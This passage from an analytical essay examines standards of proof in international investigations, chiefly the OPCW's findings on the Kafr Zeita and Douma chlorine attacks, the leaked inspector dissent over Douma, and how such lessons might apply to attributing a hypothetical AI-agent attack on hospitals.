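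In the IIT's first report, on three attacks in March 2017 on the Syrian town of Ltamenah, the OPCW (2020) defined reasonable grounds as a sufficient and reliable body of information that would allow an "ordinarily prudent person" to believe that someone was involved. The next sentence sets a stricter test, that an objective observer *would* conclude that a violation had taken place. A footnote then calls the standard "akin to 'reasonable suspicion'", which is weaker. The team was probably trying to show that respected bodies used similar standards, but critics and supporters could each choose the description they preferred.

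The International Criminal Court (ICC), which tries individuals for war crimes and other grave crimes, requires stronger proof at each stage of a case. Its judges need reasonable grounds to issue an arrest warrant, "substantial grounds" to send a case to trial, and proof beyond reasonable doubt to convict. The IIT cites the first of these standards in support of its own. A prosecutor could therefore use an IIT finding to ask for a warrant, as The Trench's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention* points out, but would need much more to convict anyone.

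An inquiry can also set a high standard for a narrow question. The UN mission that investigated the Ghouta attack in 2013 reported "clear and convincing evidence" that rockets had carried sarin, according to Al-Bab's *Quick guide to chemical weapons investigations in Syria*. The mission had no mandate to find out who had fired them.

### When the accused is a state

The International Court of Justice, which settles disputes between states, has no fixed standard of proof in its statute. In practice, its judges require stronger evidence for more serious charges. Its first case, *Corfu Channel* (1949), arose when British warships struck mines in Albanian waters. One of Britain's claims was that Yugoslavia had laid the mines with Albania's help. The judges said that a charge of such "exceptional gravity" required a degree of certainty that Britain's evidence did not reach.

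Britain still won on a lesser charge. The judges held that nobody could have laid the mines without Albania's knowledge, so Albania should have warned the ships. Because the direct evidence was on territory that Albania controlled, they let Britain rely more freely on inference, provided the inference left no room for reasonable doubt. An AI investigator would often be in Britain's position, with the best evidence on servers in a country that denies responsibility.

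In 2007, in Bosnia's genocide case against Serbia, the judges required "fully conclusive" evidence both that the acts had taken place and that they were Serbia's. They found that Bosnian Serb forces had committed genocide at Srebrenica, but that Bosnia had not proved Serbia responsible for committing it. For the charge that Serbia had failed to prevent the genocide, the judges required a high level of certainty suited to the seriousness of the allegation, and Bosnia proved that charge.

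The *Oil Platforms* case (2003) is perhaps the closest precedent for a dispute about an AI model. An American warship had hit a mine in the Persian Gulf, and other mines from the same area carried serial numbers that matched Iranian ones. The judges called this "highly suggestive, but not conclusive" evidence that Iran had laid the mine. If investigators matched the agent in the hospital attack to State A's model, the match would be similar to the serial number evidence, and they would still need to establish who had used the model.

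### Words for certainty

The JIM began with a scale of three grades of evidence, which The Trench reproduces. "Overwhelming" evidence was highly convincing, "substantial" evidence was very solid, and "sufficient" evidence was credible and reliable enough for the JIM to make a finding. A UN-sponsored truth commission for El Salvador had used the same three words in 1993, but it defined "sufficient" as more evidence for a finding than against it. The JIM's definition drops that comparison and is close to circular, since evidence is sufficient for a finding if it is good enough to make one.

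The JIM's leaders then made the lowest grade their threshold, explaining in one report that a finding needed a "sufficient degree" of supporting evidence. Three cases reached that level and three did not, according to a report to the Security Council (OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism, 2016). But for the sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun, the investigators said they were "confident" that Syria was responsible, a phrase that Human Rights Watch's *Syria* quoted in its call for action. Because "confident" is not on the scale, readers could not tell whether it meant more than "sufficient", and a hostile diplomat could ask why the investigators had not used "overwhelming", which is on the scale.

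The IAEA's best-known wording is ambiguous in a different way. Under its standard safeguards agreement, the Board of Governors can act if it finds that the agency is "not able to verify that there has been no ..." of nuclear material to weapons. This describes what inspectors know, and a government could cause the problem by building a bomb or by keeping poor records and denying inspectors some access. The state's opponents can therefore present the phrase as proof of a weapon, while the state can present it as an admission that inspectors found nothing. In June 2025, days after the Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations, IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi told CNN that inspectors had no proof of a systematic Iranian effort to build a nuclear weapon. The two statements were compatible, though many people treated them as contradictory.

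Intelligence agencies have thought hard about this problem, after finding that their own analysts meant different things by the same phrase. In 1951, American analysts wrote that a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who ran the office that produced the estimate, later asked them what odds they had meant. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

American agencies now distinguish likelihood from confidence. Likelihood is the chance that a statement is true, which a directive divides into seven bands, from "almost no chance" (1–5%) through "likely" (55–80%) to "almost certain" (95–99%). Confidence is high, moderate or low, depending on how good the sources and reasoning are. For example, someone who has tossed a coin a thousand times and seen about 500 heads can put the chance of heads at 50% with high confidence. For a bent coin that nobody has tossed,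 50% may still be the best estimate, but confidence should be low because ten tosses could change the estimate a great deal.

Likelihood and confidence are easy to confuse, so the American directive tells analysts not to put both in the same sentence. The CIA did roughly what the directive warns against in January 2025, when it said with low confidence that the COVID-19 pandemic was more likely to have come from research than from nature. Many people repeated that judgement without mentioning the low confidence.

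The IIT uses the same phrase, "reasonable grounds to believe", for all its findings, and Russia quickly exploited this. The Russian Federation's *On the OPCW Investigations into Incidents of the Alleged Use of Chemical Weapons* (2020) argued that the phrase showed that the IIT had been "unable to reach an unequivocal conclusion". This is a misreading, because the phrase sets a minimum standard, which the evidence may meet narrowly or far exceed. Supporters instead overstated the IIT's certainty. Arms Control Association's *OPCW Investigation Confirms Syria Responsible for Three Chemical Attacks in 2017* described the IIT as having "concluded with confidence", and Masterson (2020), in *OPCW Blames Syria for 2017 Attacks*, wrote that the same report left "little room for doubt". These descriptions may fairly reflect the evidence, but they express much more certainty than the standard the IIT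 claimed to meet.

### Kafr Zeita: was the attack staged?

The IIT's fifth report, on the chlorine attack at Kafr Zeita, is the fullest example of how the team applies its standard. Between March 2024 and December 2025, investigators reviewed more than 15,600 files, 53 witness statements and data from 13 samples. The Fact-Finding Mission had taken 29 of the statements, and the IIT contacted 23 witnesses itself, some more than once. It also hired nine outside experts and used four OPCW-approved laboratories and a forensic institute.

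The OPCW sets out four scenarios that the team developed before it reached a conclusion:

- Someone released a chemical on the ground and planted a cylinder from an earlier attack, so the victims' symptoms were real but the evidence of an air attack was false.
- Nobody used a chemical weapon. Someone placed an empty commercial cylinder in the valley, and people pretended to be ill for the cameras.
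- An aircraft dropped a chemical weapon.
- Someone launched or spread the chemical in another way.

The team based the two staging scenarios on the position of Syria's former government, which denied all use of chemical weapons and had argued that an attack on an open valley would have been militarily pointless.

Much of the evidence from Kafr Zeita could not show how the gas was released. The team identified 62 people with symptoms, and two toxicologists found the accounts consistent with chlorine. But people would cough in the same way whether the gas came from a helicopter or from a cylinder opened by hand. Evidence helps investigators choose between two explanations only if it is more probable under one than under the other. Most of the evidence that met this test came from the cylinder.

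Chlorine that escapes through a broken valve should leave most of its traces near the cylinder's neck. Two laboratories found 1.4 and 1.9 milligrams of chloride per gram of rust there, against 0.2 and 0.3 on the body. Rust that forms so far from the sea normally contains almost no chloride. The team also commissioned research to find a lasting trace of chlorine in the cylinder's yellow paint. The researchers identified a chlorinated fatty acid, and a laboratory found 21 times as much of it near the neck as on the body.

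Bleach can leave the same trace in paint, so someone could still have faked the evidence with bleach. The team ruled this out using a piece of the brass valve, which looked red-brown in photographs taken about 15 hours after the attack. Brass is an alloy of copper and zinc, and chlorine gas removes zinc from its surface. The valve's metal was 62% copper inside but about 95% copper at the surface. In a forensic laboratory's tests, similar brass turned red-brown within 30 minutes of exposure to chlorine gas. Bleach turned it black-green, and hydrochloric acid produced only a faint brown after a day.

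The colour also gave a rough date for the gas release. By April 2017 a pale crust had covered the brass on the Kafr Zeita cylinder. On a cylinder from a later attack, at Saraqib, the brass was red-brown after less than 12 hours and had visibly changed by the fourteenth day. So the Kafr Zeita cylinder must have released its gas recently, and the team knew of no other chlorine-cylinder attack nearby around that time. This is good evidence that the cylinder was not an old one that had been recycled, although the team compared it with only one other cylinder and had no photographs of that one taken between the first and fourteenth days.

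The damage to the cylinder rules out a possibility that the chemistry leaves open, that a forger brought a full cylinder of chlorine to the valley and broke it open there. The cylinder's nose had bulged outwards, and a ballistics expert's simulations reproduced the bulge with an impact at 120 metres per second, within 20 degrees of a right angle to the ground. The Fact-Finding Mission had found no trace of explosives. An object dropped from the valley's sides, which are only 20 to 30 metres high, would reach about 24 metres per second at most. To reach 120, it would have to fall more than 700 metres, even without air resistance.

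A second expert ran over 40,000 simulated drops. The evidence fitted a slow helicopter above 800 metres, a fast helicopter above 550 metres, or an aeroplane flying unusually slowly at no more than 150 metres. The team rejected the aeroplane because 20 direct witnesses had seen or heard a helicopter, and no witness described the flight path an aeroplane would have needed. It also judged the cylinder's homemade metal cradle too weak to hang under a wing. The cylinder was too big for any known launcher in the war and had no rocket motor.

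The team's final argument against staging is weaker than it looks because it relies on the IIT's earlier findings that the Syrian government carried out later attacks. Kafr Zeita was the first known attack with this design of cylinder, cradle and fins, which then became the usual one for government chlorine attacks. The team reasoned that someone staging the attack would have copied an existing government design and could not have predicted the next one. This is persuasive to anyone who accepts the earlier findings, but someone who thinks that rebels staged all the attacks would expect them to keep using their own design. The impact damage is much better evidence because it does not depend on any previous report.

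### From a helicopter to an air force

The team relied more on elimination to identify the helicopter's operator. It listed 13 airbases within range of the Mi-8/17, the type of helicopter it thought had carried the cylinder. Rebels, who flew no crewed aircraft, held six of the bases. The team excluded Aleppo's airport because it was too close to the front line for such a mission, and satellite images showed Mi-8/17s at only four of the remaining six. At least five spotters, members of a network that watched the bases and listened to pilots' radios, said the helicopter had come from Hama. But the network around Hama was new and not yet fully working.

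In September 2025 Syria's new authorities gave the team flight records for Hama on the day of the attack, but the records did not include the flight. Experts advised that the old air force could well have left a chemical mission out of its official records, and this is plausible. But if the records had shown a helicopter taking off at 7 p.m., the team would surely have counted that in favour of its conclusion, so the missing entry must count at least slightly against it. Russian forces also flew Mi-8/17s over Syria and shared control of the airspace above Kafr Zeita. The team wrote that it had no information that anyone other than the Syrian air force operated this helicopter.

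The evidence that an aircraft dropped a chlorine cylinder is therefore stronger than the evidence about where the aircraft came from and who controlled it, yet the same standard of "reasonable grounds" applies to the whole conclusion. A conclusion that depends on several findings is less certain than any one of them. If six independent findings each had a 90% chance of being right, the chance that all six were right would be about 53%. The Kafr Zeita findings support one another, so 53% would be too low for them, but a reader of the conclusion cannot tell which finding is most likely to be wrong.

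The team did hold some claims back. It had recordings that supposedly captured the pilot talking to flight control at Hama, but could not authenticate them. It believed such an attack needed orders, and it had information that senior commanders had delegated the authority to use chlorine, but it did not identify who ordered this attack because the evidence about the chain of command did not meet its standard.

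### Who held the cylinder?

Chain of custody is the record of who held a piece of evidence, and when, which shows that nobody altered it. The OPCW received the Kafr Zeita cylinder on 12 April 2017, more than six months after the attack, and has kept it ever since. From that date the record is careful. When the IIT took 12 new samples in October 2024, OPCW laboratory staff followed a set procedure:

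1. They checked each sample's code, description and seal number.
2. They divided the samples into fresh containers.
3. They added control samples, some with a known chemical in them and some without, to expose contamination or a missed detection.
4. They sent the material to two approved laboratories, whose staff checked the seals again.

The team kept its digital files on a network with no outside connection, in a system that logged every use and did not let anyone change the log.

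The first six months are harder to document. To cover them, the team authenticated photographs and videos from the morning after the attack, and a munitions specialist who examined the cylinder concluded that it was the one in the pictures. Matching an object to pictures works well for a dented steel cylinder with a stamped serial number, but it would not work for a bag of soil, which looks like any other bag of soil.

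Investigators of the hospital attack would have both kinds of evidence. They could seize a server and record its serial number, but they might receive the crucial logs as ordinary files weeks later. If someone had calculated a cryptographic hash of each file on the first day (a short code that changes if anyone alters the file), investigators could later show that the contents had not changed since. The hash would not prove that a log was accurate when it was made. Faking the bulge in the cylinder would have taken great skill, but an intruder who controls a computer can often rewrite its logs in minutes. An AI inquiry would therefore need logs from several organisations that the same intruder was unlikely to control.

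### The objections

Russia's complaints about the IIT's first report apply to much of its later work. Russia argued that a remote investigation, without a visit or Syria's participation, "essentially defeats the purpose". The first report had already explained that Syria had refused to cooperate, that the IIT could not compel it to, and that other international inquiries had also worked from outside a country. The team also chose not to treat the refusal as evidence of guilt, which was more generous than it had to be, given the freedom that the judges allowed Britain in the *Corfu Channel* case.

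Russia's complaint about remote work is hard to sympathise with, because its ally, the Syrian government, had made remote work necessary. But Russia had some grounds for it. In April 2017, Russia and Iran had proposed an OPCW inspection of the Syrian airbase at Shayrat, and the United States and its allies had voted the proposal down. The Kafr Zeita investigation can be criticised on similar grounds, though less strongly. After Assad's fall, the team had permission to go anywhere in Syria, but security and logistics kept it from reaching the valley before the investigation ended. Its experts advised that a badly damaged site would offer little evidence after so many years, which is probably right.

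Russia also challenged the chain of custody, saying that nobody could be sure the samples came from Ltamenah. The Fact-Finding Mission had received them in a third country, months after the attacks and mostly from the White Helmets, a rescue organisation in rebel areas. In the report Russia was criticising, the OPCW had said that the team assessed custody records from before and after the secretariat received the samples, and checked information against separate sources.

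Such checks depend on the sources being independent. Five witnesses who heard the same radio message amount to one source. Russia counted more than 50 references to specialists and institutes that the first report did not name, and objected that many of the organisations that helped the team were hostile to the Syrian government. The team also received information from 16 governments, and outsiders cannot check how much it relied on those governments' intelligence. The OPCW says that its outside experts for Kafr Zeita came from three regions and had not worked on the case before. It asked organisations that introduced witnesses to ensure that nobody had pressured the witnesses, and it did not pay the organisations for this help. Physical evidence is the best answer to these concerns, because a ballistics expert can test the damage to a cylinder without trusting the person who handed it over.

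The published Kafr Zeita report also has many redactions, mostly of the names of officers and officials. The full paragraphs are in a classified annex that every OPCW member government, including Russia's, can read but the public cannot. This seems a fair compromise for names, but it does little to help journalists or independent scientists test the reasoning.

Some of Russia's objections were specific and deserved a detailed answer. Russia pointed out that a witness had told the Fact-Finding Mission that one crater at Ltamenah was about 1.5 metres wide, while the IIT put it at 2.5 metres. Russia also cited an admission in the first report that no single chemical could prove the use of chlorine gas. The research on paint and brass for the Kafr Zeita report largely fills that gap, whether or not Russia's criticism prompted it.

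The argument over sarin is more difficult. According to the Arms Control Association, the JIM had found an impurity in sarin from Khan Shaykhun that matched samples the OPCW had kept from Syria's declared stockpile, and the IIT found a strong correlation at Ltamenah too. Russia replied that the recipe was no longer secret and someone else could have copied it, because Syria had given its production method to the OPCW and the United States had destroyed some of the ingredients on one of its ships. The IIT knew of nobody else who had made sarin in this way, and Syria had weakened a possible defence by insisting that its stockpile had always been under its full control. Still, Russia's question was relevant, because a match identifies a culprit only if few others could have produced it. Tracing an incident to an AI model that anyone can download would therefore not be enough to identify who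 was responsible.

### What a stated standard adds

A public standard of proof makes it harder for investigators to accept weaker evidence for a conclusion they like. The JIM left nearly half of its cases open, and the IIT declined to say who had ordered the Kafr Zeita attack. Their other findings are more believable as a result, because a team that wanted only to accuse Assad would have had little reason to leave these questions unanswered. A standard also helps governments decide how to use a finding. Reasonable grounds may justify further inspections, an arrest warrant or a vote of censure, while a claim for reparations at the International Court of Justice would need stronger proof.

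Investigators apply the standard of proof to their own evidence, and outsiders who cannot see that evidence have to trust them. Better wording of the standard will also not satisfy a government that has decided to reject the result. When the JIM said it was "confident" about Khan Shaykhun, the Russian Federation (2017) complained about the chain of custody, unidentified witnesses and the lack of a site visit. Russia made the same complaints in 2020, when the IIT used the more modest "reasonable grounds".

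An AI investigator could improve on the IIT's single phrase by answering each question separately. For the hospitals, it might report that an AI agent almost certainly caused the failures, that the agent very likely ran on State A's model, and that State C was likely involved, though it had low confidence in this last judgement. This would be more honest than giving one verdict for the whole chain, but it would also show State C's diplomats which finding was weakest. That may be one reason investigators who expect their findings to be disputed prefer a single standard.

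## What happens when a finding is attacked from inside and outside?

Russia disputed the IIT's findings from the start, but the most damaging criticism of the OPCW's work in Syria came from two of its own inspectors. Their criticism concerned Douma, a rebel-held town on the edge of Damascus that government forces were about to retake. On the evening of 7 April 2018, people there reported poison gas at two apartment buildings. A week later, the United States, Britain and France punished Syria's government with air strikes. If rebels had staged the attack, the government had been punished for something it didn't do.

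The OPCW's Fact-Finding Mission visited the buildings on 21 and 25 April and saw a yellow gas cylinder in each, one on a rooftop balcony with its nose in a hole in the concrete floor, and the other on a bed in a room with a large hole in the ceiling. On 1 March 2019 the mission reported "reasonable grounds" to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical as a weapon. It called the chemical "likely" to be chlorine and thought it "possible" that the cylinders were the source, as *Leaked OPCW documents* (2019) recounts. DW's *OPCW confirms chemical attack in Syria* (2019) noted that the mission did not assign blame.

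### The leaks

In May 2019 a group of mostly British academics, the Working Group on Syria, Propaganda and Media, published an internal paper by an OPCW inspector, Ian Henderson. Henderson had compared the damage to the cylinders and the roofs with the damage he would expect if the cylinders had fallen from an aircraft. He thought it more likely that someone had placed both cylinders by hand. The mission's final report did not mention his paper.

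That October, a second former inspector, using the name "Alex", spoke to a panel convened by the Courage Foundation, which supports whistleblowers. The panel included José Bustani, the OPCW's first Director-General. WikiLeaks published an email on 23 November, five more documents on 14 December and another batch on 27 December. Supporters of the Russian and Syrian governments hailed the two men as whistleblowers, according to *Chemical weapons agency employees leaked information, inquiry finds*.

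The OPCW opened an inquiry into the leaks. Its *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020), which called Henderson "Inspector A" and his colleague "Inspector B", drew on interviews with 29 people, emails and other records. Both inspectors refused to take part. The investigators found that Henderson had recruited university professors to help with his calculations, against his team leader's instructions, and had falsely told them that the OPCW was engaging them. He gave them a USB drive that he said held only public material, but it also held files from the OPCW's most sensitive class. Inspector B kept discussing confidential evidence with OPCW staff after he left. The investigators could not establish who had sent Henderson's paper to the website.

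If the account is right, these are serious breaches, but they have no bearing on how the cylinders got there. *OPCW Tries to Discredit Whistleblowers in Response to Douma Leaks* (2020) correctly criticized the inquiry for not addressing the substance of the leaks. The OPCW addressed it only piecemeal, over almost four years.

### The changed draft

The first email WikiLeaks published is dated 22 June 2018, when the mission was preparing an interim report. In it, an inspector complained that officials had rewritten the team's draft and made the case for chlorine look stronger than it was. The new version described "high levels" of chlorinated compounds, although the laboratories had mostly found traces. A news report held by CIMPLE, a research database, summarises the charge as altering investigators' original findings.

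The complaint seems to have worked. The interim report that the OPCW (2018) issued two weeks later dropped the disputed claims and stated only that laboratories had found various chlorinated organic chemicals and that work was continuing. *Leaked OPCW documents* points out that four of the first six documents on WikiLeaks concerned this interim report. Those four are evidence of a quarrel over a text that officials then corrected. The OPCW inquiry also said that Inspector B had confirmed in writing that he agreed with the published version, but it did not explain who had rewritten the draft or why.

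### Who got a hearing

The dissenters had a better case about the later stages of the investigation. The Courage Foundation's *Analytical Points* (2019) alleged that many of the inspectors sent to Douma had no part in them. The mission had two teams, one in Damascus and one in a neighbouring country, where many people from Douma had fled. The panel noted that the team abroad had interviewed twice as many witnesses as the team in Damascus. Witnesses gave two conflicting accounts of the evening, and the panel objected that only the account supporting a chemical attack had contributed to the conclusions. *Briefing note on the final report of the OPCW Fact-Finding Mission*, from the academics who had published Henderson's paper, similarly complained that the mission had merged all the testimony into one story and considered no competing explanation.

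The medical evidence was also in dispute. Documents that WikiLeaks published on 27 December 2019 include minutes of a June 2018 meeting at which toxicologists told OPCW staff that the victims' symptoms did not match chlorine. Videos showed people who had apparently collapsed close together with foam at their mouths, whereas chlorine usually gives people time to flee. The mission's final report cautiously avoided linking the symptoms to a particular chemical, but it left out the June meeting.

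The OPCW replied mainly that the two inspectors had seen only part of the evidence. Inspector B left at the end of August 2018, and in the following months the mission did most of its analysis, examined many interviews and received laboratory results. He had also never left the command post in Damascus, because he had not finished the training required for fieldwork. Henderson was not formally a member of the mission, though he had helped take measurements at one of the sites and process the cylinders.

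This is a good answer to Inspector B, whose doubts were largely about chemistry and symptoms. It works less well against Henderson, who had handled the objects he was writing about and could be right about a dent without reading any witness statements. The argument is also awkward coming from the organisation that had decided who could see what. And it does not answer the panel's complaint about the other inspectors.

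### Two cylinders

Director-General Fernando Arias gave a separate reason for leaving Henderson's paper out of the final report. According to SABC News, he said it "pointed at possible attribution", which was outside the Fact-Finding Mission's mandate. This objection has some merit, because a cylinder dropped from the air in Douma would almost certainly have come from a government aircraft. But the mission had hired three outside experts to study how the cylinders and roofs were damaged. If their work was within its mandate, it is hard to see why Henderson's was not.

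One of the emails on WikiLeaks is harder to excuse. In February 2019 the Director-General's chief of cabinet told staff to take Henderson's paper out of the OPCW's document registry and to "remove all traces" of its delivery. This instruction did more to support the theory of a cover-up than anything in the paper, although he may have thought that an unauthorised paper had no place in an official archive.

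The IIT did have a mandate to attribute responsibility, and Henderson gave it his assessment. In its third report, the team listed his assessment and the three earlier expert reports among the material it had considered (OPCW, 2023). It found reasonable grounds to believe that at least one Syrian Arab Air Force helicopter had dropped both cylinders. The cylinder on the balcony broke open and killed 43 named people, while the other leaked slowly into an empty apartment.

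The team tested whether somebody could have thrown the cylinders from a neighbouring building. The tallest one near the bedroom stood 16 metres above its roof. The speeds below come from the team's experts, except the first, which follows from the height of the fall:

| Event | Speed on impact (metres per second) |
|---|---|
| Fall of 16 metres | About 18 |
| Breaking through the balcony floor | About 30 |
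| Reproducing the hole in the balcony floor | 55 |
| Breaking fully through the bedroom roof | At least 50 to 60, or 72 if the concrete was stronger |
| Damaging the bedroom floor as well | 125 or more |

The bedroom floor had no hole, so the cylinder there probably hit the roof at between 50 and 125 metres per second. Nobody could have achieved that speed from next door. In the team's experiments, a replica cylinder dropped 16 metres did not break through a replica roof.

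The speeds do not rule out Henderson's own suggestion that someone carried the cylinders to holes made by an earlier explosion. However, the team's ballistics expert judged the damage inconsistent with an explosive. The paint on the balcony cylinder also had a grid pattern that corresponded to a metal mesh found on the same roof, and carrying the cylinder upstairs would be unlikely to leave that mark.

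The account of the bedroom is the less satisfying of the two. The hole was diagonally across the room from the head of the bed, and the cylinder would have had to bounce off the floor to end up where it did. The explanation depends on that bounce, but the experts said only that it was possible. They disagreed about how far the balcony cylinder had fallen, because it may have struck a wall first.

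The chemistry is better evidence that the attack was real. In *Briefing to the Members of the United Nations Security Council*, the team's head, Santiago Oñate (2023), described data from 70 samples. Wood from the basement below the balcony and from the bed in the other building had the same chemical fingerprint of exposure to chlorine gas. To fake this with bleach, someone would have had to imitate how gas spreads and thins out through two buildings, without knowing where the inspectors would take samples.

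Oñate also had an answer to the toxicologists. A specialist new to the case reviewed the accounts of 55 people, and two separate models showed how the gas would have moved. The cylinder emptied quickly into the building, so the concentration was very high. Some of the dead had followed the usual advice to seek high ground in a chemical attack and climbed from the basement into the gas. This explains how chlorine could kill so many people so fast, but the 2019 report should still have included the toxicologists' earlier opinion so that readers could weigh it.

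The team used flight observations to identify the aircraft. Five Mi-8/17 helicopters took off from Dumayr airbase between 19:00 and 19:38 and flew towards Douma, where at least five were circling between 19:10 and 19:38. The other six airbases within range showed no activity at the time.

So the dissenters were probably wrong on the main question. Their complaints about process were stronger, and the IIT report did little to settle them, because the IIT was investigating the attack, not its colleagues' conduct. It did consider the staging theories in detail, which the critics had accused the Fact-Finding Mission of failing to do. But *How the OPCW's investigation of the Douma incident was nobbled* had gone much further, treating Henderson's case as a reason to reopen every earlier OPCW investigation of alleged attacks in Syria, and one badly handled dissent is weak grounds for reopening them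 all.

### Pressure from outside

While its inspectors were arguing, the OPCW was under attack from a member state. On 13 April 2018, six days after the Douma attack, Dutch military intelligence caught four officers of Russia's military intelligence service, the GRU, in The Hague. They had parked a hire car at a hotel beside the OPCW's headquarters, with equipment in the boot for breaking into its wireless network. The Dutch government expelled the men and made the case public in October. Russia denied the accusation and called the trip routine. The OPCW was working on both Douma and the Salisbury poisoning that week, so the officers' exact target is uncertain.

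A stolen document can do harm even if it is genuine. On 14 April 2018 Russia's Foreign Minister, Sergei Lavrov, said that he had confidential results from a Swiss laboratory that had tested the Salisbury samples for the OPCW. He said the laboratory had found traces of BZ, an incapacitating agent that Western armies had once held. The OPCW explained a few days later that the BZ came from a control sample, so Lavrov's claim was misleading even though it was based on a real result. The OPCW's own laboratory had prepared the control sample to check the Swiss laboratory's work.

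Russia also held rival briefings. On 26 April 2018 it brought 17 people from Douma to The Hague, including a boy who had appeared in a video from the hospital, to say there had been no chemical attack. Britain, France and the United States stayed away. In January 2020 Russia convened an informal meeting of Security Council members at which Henderson spoke by video. In October it invited Bustani to brief the Council, but too few members voted to hear him, so the Russian ambassador read out his statement. Refusing to hear Bustani was probably a mistake, because the text came out anyway and his supporters could now also say that Western governments had silenced a former head of the OPCW.

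Syria's most effective obstruction was simply never letting the IIT into Douma. It had also taken the two cylinders into storage in 2018, promising to keep them secure for its own investigation, but in July 2021 it told the OPCW that an Israeli air strike had destroyed them. The IIT had to work from photographs, measurements and the samples that the Fact-Finding Mission had taken. It also had reliable indications that medical staff and rescuers who knew about the attack had been threatened, and it avoided approaching witnesses who might be endangered by contact. When the IIT asked Russia for evidence, Russia only repeated that the 2018 decision was unlawful.

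The IIT again drew no inference from Syria's refusal to cooperate. It could reasonably have been harsher about the loss of the cylinders, which Syria had undertaken to protect.

### What turned up after Assad

Since Assad's fall in December 2024, the new authorities have cooperated with the IIT, as its report on Kafr Zeita shows. OPCW teams have also been searching for what his government hid. Syria had declared 26 sites, but the secretariat had information about more than 100 others.

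The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) reports that inspectors had visited more than 20 sites by late May 2026. At several undeclared sites in northern coastal and central Syria, they had found dozens of chemical munitions, including aerial bombs and rockets, and thousands of pages of documents. Some of the rockets were of the type that carried sarin into Ghouta in 2013, according to Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026) reports that OPCW teams verified the destruction of 42 of the bombs in August. This was the first such destruction since 2014, according to Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026).

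The discovery of these bombs and rockets almost completely vindicates one OPCW judgement. For 12 years the secretariat had told members that it could not regard Syria's declaration of its weapons as accurate and complete, while Syria insisted that it had given everything up.

The hidden weapons are much weaker evidence about particular attacks. The rockets are some evidence about Ghouta, where Assad's government had accused the rebels, because inspectors found such rockets hidden among the government's own stocks, which makes it harder to believe that only rebels had them. At Douma, the weapon was an ordinary industrial cylinder of chlorine, and a hidden store of bombs doesn't help show whether a helicopter dropped it or a rebel carried it upstairs. At most, the store removes the general defence that a government which had given up its chemical weapons had no reason to use chlorine.

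A flight log from Dumayr for 7 April 2018, or an order to load the cylinders, would settle most of the remaining doubt about Douma. Jeles (2026), in *Syria submits 100,000 documents on deposed regime's chemical program*, reported in October that Syria had given the OPCW about 100,000 documents, some of which identified the people who ordered the use of chemical weapons. The report appeared on Syria's state news agency and cited Nidal Sheikhani, who directs a Syrian centre that documents chemical attacks. The OPCW's own figures from earlier in the year are vaguer and probably count different things: more than 6,000 documents by January (Global Issues, *Syria signals renewed cooperation on chemical weapons destruction*, 2026), then 34 sealed boxes that month and three more in March with over 7,500 pages. Even a large collection may lack the record investigators need. The flight records from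 Hama, for example, did not include the helicopter the IIT was looking for.

The new government also has interests of its own. It wanted its OPCW voting rights back, and got them in July 2026. It gains at home and abroad from proof of its predecessor's crimes, and has less reason to look for papers that might embarrass the former rebels. Jaysh al-Islam, the armed group that held Douma in 2018, has since joined the new government's army, and Assad and Russia accused groups like it of staging attacks. None of this makes the documents false, but investigators should test them as strictly as they would have tested anything from Assad. That may be difficult for some of the documents, because the OPCW scanned the 7,500 pages and returned the originals, and ink can't be tested from a scan.

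Physical evidence has gone missing under the new authorities too. In January 2026, inspectors went to a site near Aleppo to see 75 undeclared cylinders and found that they had disappeared. The army opened an investigation. The Security Council heard about the loss in March (Rev, *UN Security Council Meeting on 3/10/26*, 2026). Theft or carelessness seems more likely than concealment, since Syria itself had reported the cylinders, but the loss suggests that even a cooperative government may have poor control of its evidence.

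Some witnesses have also changed their accounts. In January 2025, medics who had treated people at Douma's hospital told AFP that Assad's security officials had pressured them into denying the chemical attack. This fits the reports of threats that the IIT had heard two years earlier, and it weakens the testimony that the Courage Foundation's panel wanted the Fact-Finding Mission to take more seriously. But the medics were again speaking under a government with a position on the attack, so their new accounts are most useful where the chemistry or the flight data supports them.

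Russia has changed its tone but still rejects attribution by the OPCW. Its ambassador to the UN, Vassily Nebenzia, said in *Statement by Permanent Representative Vassily Nebenzia at a UNSC Briefing* that he was pleased that the OPCW's staff were building good working relations with the new authorities.

### How to protect a finding

Henderson's paper became public in May 2019, but the IIT did not publish its detailed answer about the cylinders until January 2023. In the meantime, anyone who asked why an OPCW engineer thought the cylinders had been planted got a reply about his job title and his USB drive. The Fact-Finding Mission could have avoided much of this by attaching his paper to its report, with a few pages explaining why it disagreed.

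Intelligence agencies already record dissent in this way. In the American estimate of October 2002 on Iraq's weapons, the State Department's analysts recorded that they did not find a compelling case that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. They were right, and their dissent later helped to show that the evidence had been open to doubt at the time. Hostile governments may quote published dissent, but in the Douma case they quoted dissent that the organisation had not published, and also claimed that someone had tried to hide it. A dissenter should also be able to read the whole file before writing, under the same secrecy rules as everyone else. The dissent will then be better informed, and the organisation cannot dismiss it as ignorant.

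The leak inquiry would have been more convincing if someone else had led it. The OPCW stressed that it had used outside investigators, but its own Deputy Director-General led them, as Melono (2020) told member states in *Opening Remarks by the OPCW Deputy Director-General*. Investigating leaks is also different from reviewing the science. The OPCW has a Scientific Advisory Board of independent experts, and a few of its members, or engineers with no connection to the OPCW, could have compared Henderson's calculations with those of the mission's three experts within months.

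They would have needed the experts' reports, which the OPCW has never published. The IIT did better by publishing the figures its trajectory model used, including the cylinder's mass (297.4 kilograms), diameter and centre of gravity, so that a sceptical engineer can build a similar model and check whether the cylinder lands the same way. It could not publish everything, because some witnesses still had family in Syria. But publishing a ballistics report rarely endangers a witness, so an organisation that withholds one should have to explain why.

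The hardest problem is how to treat the person who objects. After Douma, the OPCW announced more confidentiality training, an annual declaration by every member of staff, and a review of its code of conduct that might add further duties of secrecy, but nothing to help an inspector who believes that a report is wrong. Such an inspector needs someone outside the chain of command who can see the evidence and require a written answer, and needs to know that they will not lose their contract for going to that person. This would not have protected Henderson from discipline for misleading the professors or handing over secret files, and should not, but it might have left him with no reason to do either.

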